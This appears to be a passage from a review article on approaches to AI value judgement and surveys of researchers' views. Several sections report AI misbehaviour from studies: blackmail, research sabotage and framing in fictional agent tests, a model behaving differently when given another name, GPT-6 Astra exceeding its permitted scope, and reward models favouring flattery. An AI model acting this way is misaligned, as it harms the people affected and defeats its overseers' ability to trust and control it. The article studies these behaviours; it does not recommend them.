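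Cyc fits this pattern well. So does ARC, because general-purpose models now solve nearly all of the original puzzles, which Chollet designed to expose the weakness of deep learning. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have also risen quickly, although he and his colleagues wrote in January 2026 that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation belonged to science fiction.

Defenders of program synthesis can reply that it uses both of Sutton's general methods, search and learning. DreamCoder searches for programs and learns its library, and its designers supply only a starting language. Ellis and colleagues also tried starting it with only a handful of instructions dating back to 1959. It rediscovered the standard tools for working with lists, but it needed about a year of processor time to solve 20 introductory exercises. The researchers concluded that it makes more sense to begin with useful knowledge,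 as children seem to begin with some grasp of objects, space and other people.

Successful neural networks also have built-in structure. The networks that transformed computer vision apply the same detector at every position in a picture, because their designers knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. So the disagreement is about how much to build in. Sutton's examples suggest that general assumptions, such as that a grid contains objects, are more likely to remain useful than detailed knowledge, such as a rule about penguins.

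Chollet and colleagues also reply that systems with high scores use enormous amounts of data and computing power, which the scores don't show. They think engineering can close the remaining accuracy gap on the older ARC puzzles, but that closing the efficiency gap will take new ideas. CompressARC's small network gives this some support, though it solves far fewer puzzles than the large models.

Researchers could test the bitter lesson on language models that predict features by training much larger versions. If the models' advantage disappears as they grow, ordinary training would have learned the same things anyway. Tack and colleagues found that the advantage lasted up to 1.38 billion weights, but the larger Olmo model has 23 times as many. Even if the advantage disappeared, a developer might still want the built-in features to inspect or control a model. Sutton's argument is about which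 systems perform best, and a system can perform well without anyone being able to tell which concepts it has.

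## Research programmes that aim to give machines value judgement

Building value judgement into a machine requires deciding where its values should come from. Researchers have tried to take them from people's behaviour, their choices between answers, written principles, and the reasons people give for what they value.

### Inferring what a person wants

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring, from a person's behaviour, the reward function that the person is maximising. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in using this to give a robot human values. A robot that watches people in the morning may correctly infer that they want coffee, but it shouldn't adopt that desire as its own. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as possible,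 but someone teaching a robot to make coffee will stop to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

Their alternative is called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the reward

R(s, h, m; θ),

where s is the state of the world, h is what the person does, m is what the machine does, and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ, so it has a fixed aim, to maximise the person's reward, but has to find out what that involves.

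Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want coffee or tea. It expects her to go to the left-hand cupboard 80% of the time if she wants coffee and 30% of the time if she wants tea. She goes to the left-hand cupboard. By Bayes' rule,

P(coffee | left) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73.

The right drink is worth 10 to her, the wrong one −10, and the annoyance of being asked a question −2. The robot chooses the action with the higher expected value, so nobody has to write a rule for when to ask. Making coffee at once has an expected value of about 4.6 (7.3 − 2.7) and asking first has a value of 8, so the robot asks. Three independent clues of the same strength would raise the probability that she wants coffee to 0.95 and the value of making it at once to 9, so the robot would make it without asking.

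The 80% and the 30% in this calculation are assumptions about how the owner chooses. If the robot assumed that she tended to go to the wrong cupboard and swapped the two figures, the same observation would make coffee only 27% likely. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot settle which assumption is right. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A habit then counts as a way to save effort, and a choice made after long thought counts as better evidence of what someone wants. This may well be a good assumption, but it is still a normative one, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a machine needs.

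Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that the person in an assistance game has a reason to teach the robot. In their example, she makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Making two staples gives her 1.02, and making one of each gives her 1.00. But if she makes two staples and the robot assumes that she makes what she likes best, it can infer only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, so she gains 4.1 from the robot's items by giving up 0.02 on her own.

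In simulations with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. But the best joint strategies require someone to program both players in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is infeasible with real people.

*AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the idea up to the video game Minecraft. A simulated person, trained to imitate human players, has a building in mind, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan, which is one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The assistant completed about 27% of the work on buildings that were not in its training. However, all the tasks were buildings in one game, and each had a definite answer that the simulated person knew.

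*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines the problem as one in which the human knows the objective. People often do not, and the definition would not cover a patient who cannot decide between two treatments.

When a robot serves several people, they may also have a reason to mislead it, a problem that Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) took from the theory of voting in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Suppose the robot sets an office's temperature to the average of what two workers choose. One wants 22 degrees and knows that the other will choose 18, so she asks for 26 and gets 22. Fickinger and colleagues studied how far having to act against their own preferences would discourage people from doing this. Having to sit in a room at 26 degrees first, for example, would deter her.

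Even if all this worked, the robot would only be predicting and serving its owner's values. If the owner's θ included a wish to humiliate a colleague, the best robot by this standard would help her do it.

### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models more often ask people which of two answers is better. They usually assume that a rater chooses answer a over answer b with probability

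P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where r(a) and r(b) are scores for the two answers. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Raters therefore tend to choose the better answer but sometimes make mistakes.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the second network, called the reward model, learns to estimate the scores. Training adjusts its weights so that the formula assigns a higher probability to the choices the raters made. The reward model's scores then serve as the language model's reward.

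Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of compared responses. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) note in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that these methods work on very large models, but that it is hard to trace how any one comparison affects what a model says.

Suppose seven out of ten raters prefer answer a. The gap in scores that fits best is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether the seven liked the answer because it was honest, because it was long or because it flattered them. The gap is also the same whether seven raters were sure of one answer and three of the other, or all ten were undecided. The average therefore records how often people preferred an answer, but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept for this reason, in contrast to thick concepts such as honesty or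 health, which describe something as well as evaluating it.

The missing reasons matter in new cases. Someone who values honesty because it lets people trust each other will object to a false invoice but not to a bluff at poker. A score attached to past answers doesn't include that reason. Reasons also distinguish moral progress from a change in taste. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that if we look only at preferences, a society's rejection of slavery is just another change in preference.

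Using a single score also assumes that any two options can be compared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who could stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better, yet not think they are equally good. If she thought they were exactly equal, an extra hundred dollars with one option would make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A rater who is forced to choose will pick more or less at random, and the reward model will score the two options as equal.

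Promises cause another problem because many learning systems use a reward that depends only on the present state of the world, and keeping a promise can lead to the same state as breaking it. Designers can add a record of past promises to the state, but they have to know beforehand that promises matter.

Defenders of learning from comparisons can reply that raters do choose for reasons, and that a large network might have to learn those reasons to predict their choices in unfamiliar cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models seem to capture roughly what many evaluative words mean. But the network is still trained to predict whatever the raters choose. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate flattering advisers more highly. A network that ignored flattery would predict those people's choices less well, and further training would make it take flattery into account.

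Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer to model human choice in three stages. Separate procedures evaluate the options by standards such as helpfulness or honesty, another procedure weighs the results against each other where it can, and the person then decides. Some pairs of options may stay unranked. For AI systems, they propose that the people affected negotiate standards suited to each system's role, such as that of a good assistant. Neither proposal is yet a working system.

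### Training on written principles

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. As Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, a model answers a question, criticises its answer against a written list of principles, and revises it. Developers train the model on the revised answers. The model then writes more answers and evaluates them against the same principles, and developers use these evaluations to train a reward model. This second stage resembles learning from comparisons, except that a model that reads the principles replaces the human raters.

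OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", from 2024, trains a model to reason about the relevant policy before it answers. Such reasoning takes more computation, but Levine and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models more helpful and less harmful.

Developers have since written much longer documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, in *Scaling Laws* (2026), put its length at 20,000 words and discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one relies more on judgement about the situation. Anthropic explains its reasons in the document because it thinks this makes Claude more likely to develop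 good values in training, though it concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to them. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec.

Edelman and colleagues object that text does not determine how a model will apply it. Suppose a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could supply them, refuse so that the student learns something, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three are helpful in some sense. If developers add "but be safe" after a harmful answer, the model may start refusing every medical question. A document that explains why helpfulness matters should work better than a bare instruction, but developers can only find out by testing the trained model.

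### Whether principles carry over to new cases

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran such tests at Anthropic. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct (%) |
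|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| About 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations | 15 |
| Examples that also tend to discuss the ethical reasons for the behaviour | about 3 |
| Conversations giving advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1 |
| The same conversations, without a final rewriting of the advice to fit the constitution | 19 |

After training only on conversations in which it advised people about their dilemmas, the model behaved better when it faced a dilemma as an agent. The conversations came to about 3 million tokens, while the researchers needed about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test to get the same result. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct, whereas training on near-copies of the test had mostly improved performance on that test.

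In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though they had not written the stories to address blackmail. Gains from this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating the behaviour. The results in the table are consistent with this, but the examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways. The last row shows how much the final rewriting contributed, but the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it.

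The training may also have taught the model to play a character. Before the training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the test for the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. A model that acted on principles would behave equally well under any name, so repeating the name test after the training would help show whether the model does. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and it used only a few invented scenarios that are very different from a real agent's work.

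*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduced a constitution at the start of pretraining. To measure the effect, the researchers had Claude Fable 5 sort 16 classes of value into those the constitution clearly ranks high, those it clearly ranks low, and eight in between. The priorities of the two models trained this way agreed with the constitution 75% and 65% of the time, compared with 28% to 32% for models trained by other methods. The researchers warn that the match between these classes and the constitution is partly forced. Even a model with the right priorities can misjudge what counts as harm in a particular case.

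Other researchers have looked for a model's priorities inside the network. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses labelled examples of conflicts between two values to find the direction in the network that represents the difference between them. For example, a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional brings helpfulness into conflict with harmlessness. These directions can be added, so the direction from honesty to helpfulness plus the direction from helpfulness to harmlessness should give the direction from honesty to harmlessness, even with no labelled examples of that conflict.

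Across five models, scores for pairs without labels averaged between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method worked best for conflicts that involved helpfulness or autonomy, and less well for conflicts between two protective values. Developers could therefore use it as a warning sign, but could not rely on it to certify a model.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), from October, researchers train models on one value at a time and measure how far this changes the models' adherence to other values. For example, training for honesty might make a model less tactful. The researchers want to predict such effects before training. If developers could do that reliably, they would depend less on trial and error and have something closer to a method.

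### Collecting reasons from the public

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted an AI's values to come from the public instead of a company, and to include people's reasons. They define a value as a criterion someone uses in choosing that is not merely a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with a close friend needs it to be open and wants it to be intimate, but only the wish for intimacy reflects what matters to her.

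They collected values as follows:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what an AI should pay attention to when it answers a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when the participant acted on it.
2. The chatbot turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to.
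3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser.
4. If a majority say yes, an arrow joins the two cards for that kind of situation. The cards and arrows make up a "moral graph".

The researchers rank the cards with PageRank, the algorithm Google first used for web pages. If one participant thinks A is wiser than B, and another thinks D is wiser than A, D gets some credit from both votes.

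They tried this on three contentious questions with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. The result had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small circle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. On the abortion question, participants who had had or considered an abortion most often stated the value "informed autonomy". That value rose in the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, although nobody had identified these participants as experts.

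The stories are the weakest part of the process. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could check this by also telling each story with the change reversed. If participants approved of both directions, they would be responding to the storytelling.

The researchers also tested whether the cards applied to other questions. Participants chose cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time they saw them, and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It could also mean that the cards are so general that they fit advice about abortion and advice about homework equally well.

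The 2024 paper describes how one might train a model on the graph but does not train one. At each point in a conversation, a program would look up the highest-ranked card for the situation, and people or another model would rate the answers by that card. Even then, the ranking would still be a survey of which values people think are wiser, though a richer one than a vote between answers.

### Thick models of value

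Edelman and colleagues place the moral graph in a larger programme that they call thick models of value. They want a system's way of representing values to restrict what can count as one, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. They describe four kinds of restriction. A value may need to:

- have a certain form or subject, such as being part of living well and not just a means to it;
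- be connected to a real practice, as a norm is when a community accepts it;
- pass a basic test of fitness, such as remaining useful from many points of view;
- improve on an earlier value, for instance by correcting an omission in it.

The last kind could help when values conflict. If honesty and tact lead to different answers, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first. The restrictions are also meant to prevent distortion. For example, a person's wish for meaningful connection can become "engagement" in a recommendation system and then "daily active users" in the company's accounts, a figure that does not distinguish friendship from compulsive scrolling.

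Edelman and colleagues say that their programme leaves people free to choose their own values. But its restrictions exclude some values, and people disagree about which to exclude. For example, someone who thinks obedience to God is the highest value may not accept that it has to prove useful from many points of view. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

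### Reasoning about what people would agree to

Contractualists think the right action is one that the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Levine and colleagues propose this as the standard for AI, but working out such an agreement takes time, so they want systems to choose how much effort to spend. They measure how good an arrangement is by multiplying together everyone's gains from it. If two people can share a total gain of 10, an equal split scores 25 (5 × 5) and a split of 9 and 1 scores only 9. The system then chooses the way of thinking m that maximises the expected value of

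(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using m).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that following a rule would bring two people gains of 1 each and take 0.1 in effort, for a net value of 0.9 (1 × 1 − 0.1). Simulating a negotiation between them takes 2 in effort. If the simulation would find an arrangement with gains of 3 and 2, its net value is 4 (3 × 2 − 2), and the system should run it. If it would only lead back to the rule, its net value is −1 (1 × 1 − 2), and the system should follow the rule without simulating.

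Levine and colleagues tested part of this on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague who cannot be reached. In the easy half, following the relevant rule gives the right answer, while in the hard half, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. The researchers prompted four existing models, without further training, to follow rules, simulate a negotiation, choose between these methods, or give a simple judgement.

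Models that followed rules did badly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both kinds of case but produced the most text. Choosing between the methods gave high accuracy with less text. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, assuming that contractualism is true, so the scores measure how well the models apply the theory, not whether its answers are right.

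Giving agents more freedom to break rules is also risky. In tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes went outside its permitted scope because an action seemed harmless. An agent that reasons about what others would accept has to get this right, and its judgement may be biased if breaking a rule would help it finish its task.

### Prediction, obedience or judgement

The table compares the four approaches on the questions about procedure, results, new cases and verification. The last row shows what each currently produces.

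| | Behaviour | Comparisons | Written principles | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can another team follow it? | Yes, after assuming how people choose | Yes | Yes, in outline | Yes for collecting values and for prompting, not yet for training |
| Has anyone built something? | Simulated robots and a Minecraft assistant | Yes, many widely used language models | Yes, including Claude | A moral graph and some prompts |
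| Does it work on new cases? | On new buildings in one game | Often, but it can reward flattery | Partly, in fictional tests | With prompting, on cases the researchers wrote |
| Can anyone verify the judgement? | Only where researchers already know what the person wants | Only agreement with raters | Conduct in tests and, roughly, some priorities | People can inspect the graph, but not yet a model trained on it |
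| What does it produce? | Value prediction | Value prediction | Obedience to a text, possibly with some use of its reasons | A survey of values, and reasoning within a given theory |

Training on written principles is the hardest approach to classify as obedience or judgement. An employee who follows the company handbook only because it is the handbook is obeying it. If she follows it because its reasons convince her, she is exercising judgement and will notice when a rule defeats its own purpose. Researchers could look for the same difference in a model by training it on a document that, to protect patients, forbids sharing their records, and then giving it a case in which silence would put a patient in danger.

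In Levine and colleagues' hard cases, too, the person the rule protects would want an exception. When the researchers asked for a simple judgement without suggesting a method, the models did noticeably worse on these cases than on the easy ones. Existing models can therefore reason about the purpose of a rule when someone tells them how, but less reliably on their own. Testing models before and after training on a constitution that explains its reasons would show whether such training narrows that gap.

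## What researchers say when they are surveyed

A few surveys have measured researchers' disagreement about how far these programmes can go. Most of the questions were about intelligence or future progress, and only one survey included a direct question about whether a machine could understand language.

### An even split in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the respondents who took a side, 51% agreed that "some generative model trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, could understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense".

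The published results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, roughly 5% of the 6,300 or so who met that condition. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 5 points, too wide to show which side had the majority.

The sample was also not random. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Americans were more likely to agree with the statement (61%) than Europeans (31%). If Americans had made up 35% of the sample and agreement within each region had stayed the same, about 45% of all respondents would have agreed. Men were also more likely to agree (58%) than women (37%).

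Agreement rose to 67% when the model could also learn from images, sensors or its own actions. The remaining third held a view close to the strongest version of the claim, that such a machine is impossible, though they were judging one broad family of models, not every conceivable machine. Respondents who agreed could still think that no model in 2022 understood anything and that nobody knew how much data would be enough.

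### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Michael et al. also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51 | 49 |
| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 36 | 47 |
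| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17 | 47 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72 | 58 |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82 | 53 |

The guess about understanding was almost exactly right, but this is weak evidence that respondents could predict the answer. They picked one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and the average guess was near 50% for most of these statements, whatever the true answer was.

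Respondents' guess about their colleagues' views on scale was the least accurate in the survey. Michael and colleagues connect it with Sutton's bitter lesson, which NLP researchers accepted far less than they thought their colleagues did. The survey shows that the field as a whole had not put its faith in scale in 2022, but it doesn't show whether that faith would have been justified.

The first two rows show that respondents also disagreed about how to test for understanding. At least about 15% must have thought that a text-only model could understand language but that text-only tests, the most common kind, could not measure its understanding.

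People who thought text-only models could understand also tended to think that recent work was leading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a machine that matches people at most intellectual work (a correlation of 0.42). They were less likely to think that NLP would need explicit representations of grammar and meaning (−0.38). Some of the answers about understanding may therefore reflect general optimism or pessimism about language models. Michael and colleagues suspect that respondents were partly signalling which camp they belonged to.

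### Opinion after ChatGPT

None of the later surveys described here repeats the 2022 question. The closest is the one reported in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025). Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers in fields from NLP to neuroscience completed the survey. The organisers recruited them through mailing lists and social media, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

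When asked which abilities current systems such as ChatGPT lacked, 36% of respondents ticked language understanding. Opinion may have changed since the even split of 2022, as Højer and colleagues infer from this figure, but the figure is poor evidence for it. They asked about existing systems, while the earlier question was about what some model could do with enough data.

An empty box also doesn't mean the respondent thought the system had the ability. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% of respondents left the box for embodiment empty. Many probably ticked only the boxes they were sure of.

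The other answers suggest that respondents had different ideas of understanding. More than half (54%) said that current systems lacked generalisation, which the questionnaire defined as success with new types of data and situations. So at least 18% said that systems lacked generalisation but did not say that they lacked understanding, which would be an odd combination for anyone who defines understanding by success in new cases.

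Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be. More respondents called ants intelligent than chatbots, and fewer still called amoebas intelligent. About 86% of computational linguists said the systems were not intelligent, while about 45% of cognitive scientists thought they were. Senior researchers were more sceptical than students and postdocs. The survey was taken when reasoning models had only just appeared, and 43% of respondents did not consider language understanding relevant to intelligence.

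### Whether present approaches are enough

The most widely reported survey appears in a report by a panel of 24 researchers, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), over three-quarters of respondents agreed that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI.

Journalists made the result sound stronger than it was. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* gives the figure as 76% but says the question was about large language models, when it covered all current approaches. "Dead end" is also too strong, because a respondent could doubt that scaling alone would be enough and still expect language models to be an important part of whatever succeeds.

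Fortune presented the result as support for LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. The result supports his doubts about scaling, but it does not show that the respondents preferred his alternative, since people can reject scaling for many reasons. The panel's reasons, as summarised in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, included language models' trouble with long-term planning and their inability to keep learning.

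The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 53% were in North America. AAAI's description of the sample gives no response rate. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% figure may come from far fewer than 475 people.

Only 31% of respondents chose to answer the questions on embodiment. Of these, 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research, which is about 110 people, or 23% of the whole sample. Respondents who chose this topic were probably more interested in robots than their colleagues, so the 75% figure may overstate support among the whole sample.

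It is also hard to say whether later events have proved the majority wrong. Training models on problems with checkable answers was still new in March 2025, and it has since contributed to large gains in mathematics. Respondents might disagree about whether that counts as scaling up a current approach or as a new method.

### Which direction looks most promising

Many researchers expect machines to need some techniques that people design, such as explicit logic. In the AAAI survey, respondents estimated the minimum share of these symbolic techniques that a system would need for human-level reasoning. The estimate was at least half for 61.8% of them and at least three-quarters for 24.8%. Only slightly more than half of the sample answered the questions on reasoning. The meaning of "half" is also unclear for a system like AlphaProof, in which a neural network proposes steps and a program checks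 them.

The 2022 survey had similar results, with 51% of respondents agreeing that some important problems would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, and 50% agreeing that some would require explicit linguistic structure. These answers are encouraging for people who want to build concepts into machines. But respondents gave them before language models became much better at a wide range of tasks without most of that structure, and nobody has surveyed the same people again.

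Such questions also let respondents approve of several directions at once. When Michael and colleagues made people choose one likely source of the most influential advances of the next ten years, the most popular answer, with 33%, was better formulation of problems and tasks. Respondents had expected hardware and data to come first.

### Little evidence on value judgement

The surveys contain much less about values. Michael and colleagues asked about the ethics of NLP research, and Højer and colleagues left moral judgement off their list of abilities. AAAI's summary of the answers on ethics covers risks such as misinformation and loss of privacy, and what people should do about them, but not whether a machine could judge what is right.

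The closest survey question is about trustworthiness, which the AAAI panel took to include respect for human values. Around 60% of respondents disagreed that researchers would soon solve it, and 59% thought the notion was currently ill-defined. But trustworthiness also includes being robust and easy to understand. Respondents could have been thinking of those qualities instead, so we can infer very little from the answers about their views on values in particular.

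### Forecasts and what happened

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check than opinions about whether machines will ever understand. The Forecasting Research Institute collects such forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events of many kinds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

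The experts' record suggests that they have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). In the newer forecasts, the median predictions for a hard programming test were low, although a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

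In the spring of 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the length of software task that a model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and the starting figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. If the true figure is well above these, all three groups will have underestimated progress again.

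This record is a good reason to distrust the argument that a machine won't pass a test because most experts doubt it will. It is weaker evidence about understanding. Someone who wrongly predicted a low score on MATH may still be right that a high score does not show a grasp of the concepts, and skill at forecasting scores does not make someone an authority on what understanding is.

The record also consists mainly of three tests, and the experts who made those forecasts are not the people who answered the AAAI survey. It therefore doesn't show that every sceptical majority is wrong by the same amount.

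The panel's organisers asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the organisers first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be slow could still have answered 23% if she expected that share of her colleagues to choose "rapid". According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

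### Why a majority would not settle the question

Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. This was reasonable, because any definition would have drawn objections and might have decided the answer. But two respondents could agree about everything a model does and everything inside it, and still answer differently because one thinks understanding requires conscious experience. Their disagreement about the word would appear in the results as a disagreement about machines. A future survey could separate the two by asking about particular abilities before asking about understanding.

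Even if all 327 respondents had said that some text-only model could understand language, engineers would still have no method for training such a model or for recognising it once they had trained it. Many researchers seem aware that recognising it would be a problem. Højer and colleagues found that 62% of the people they surveyed thought there was no adequate test of intelligence. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on evaluation, 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in testing was holding back research, and the largest group (40%) chose the lack of suitable methods as the biggest obstacle.
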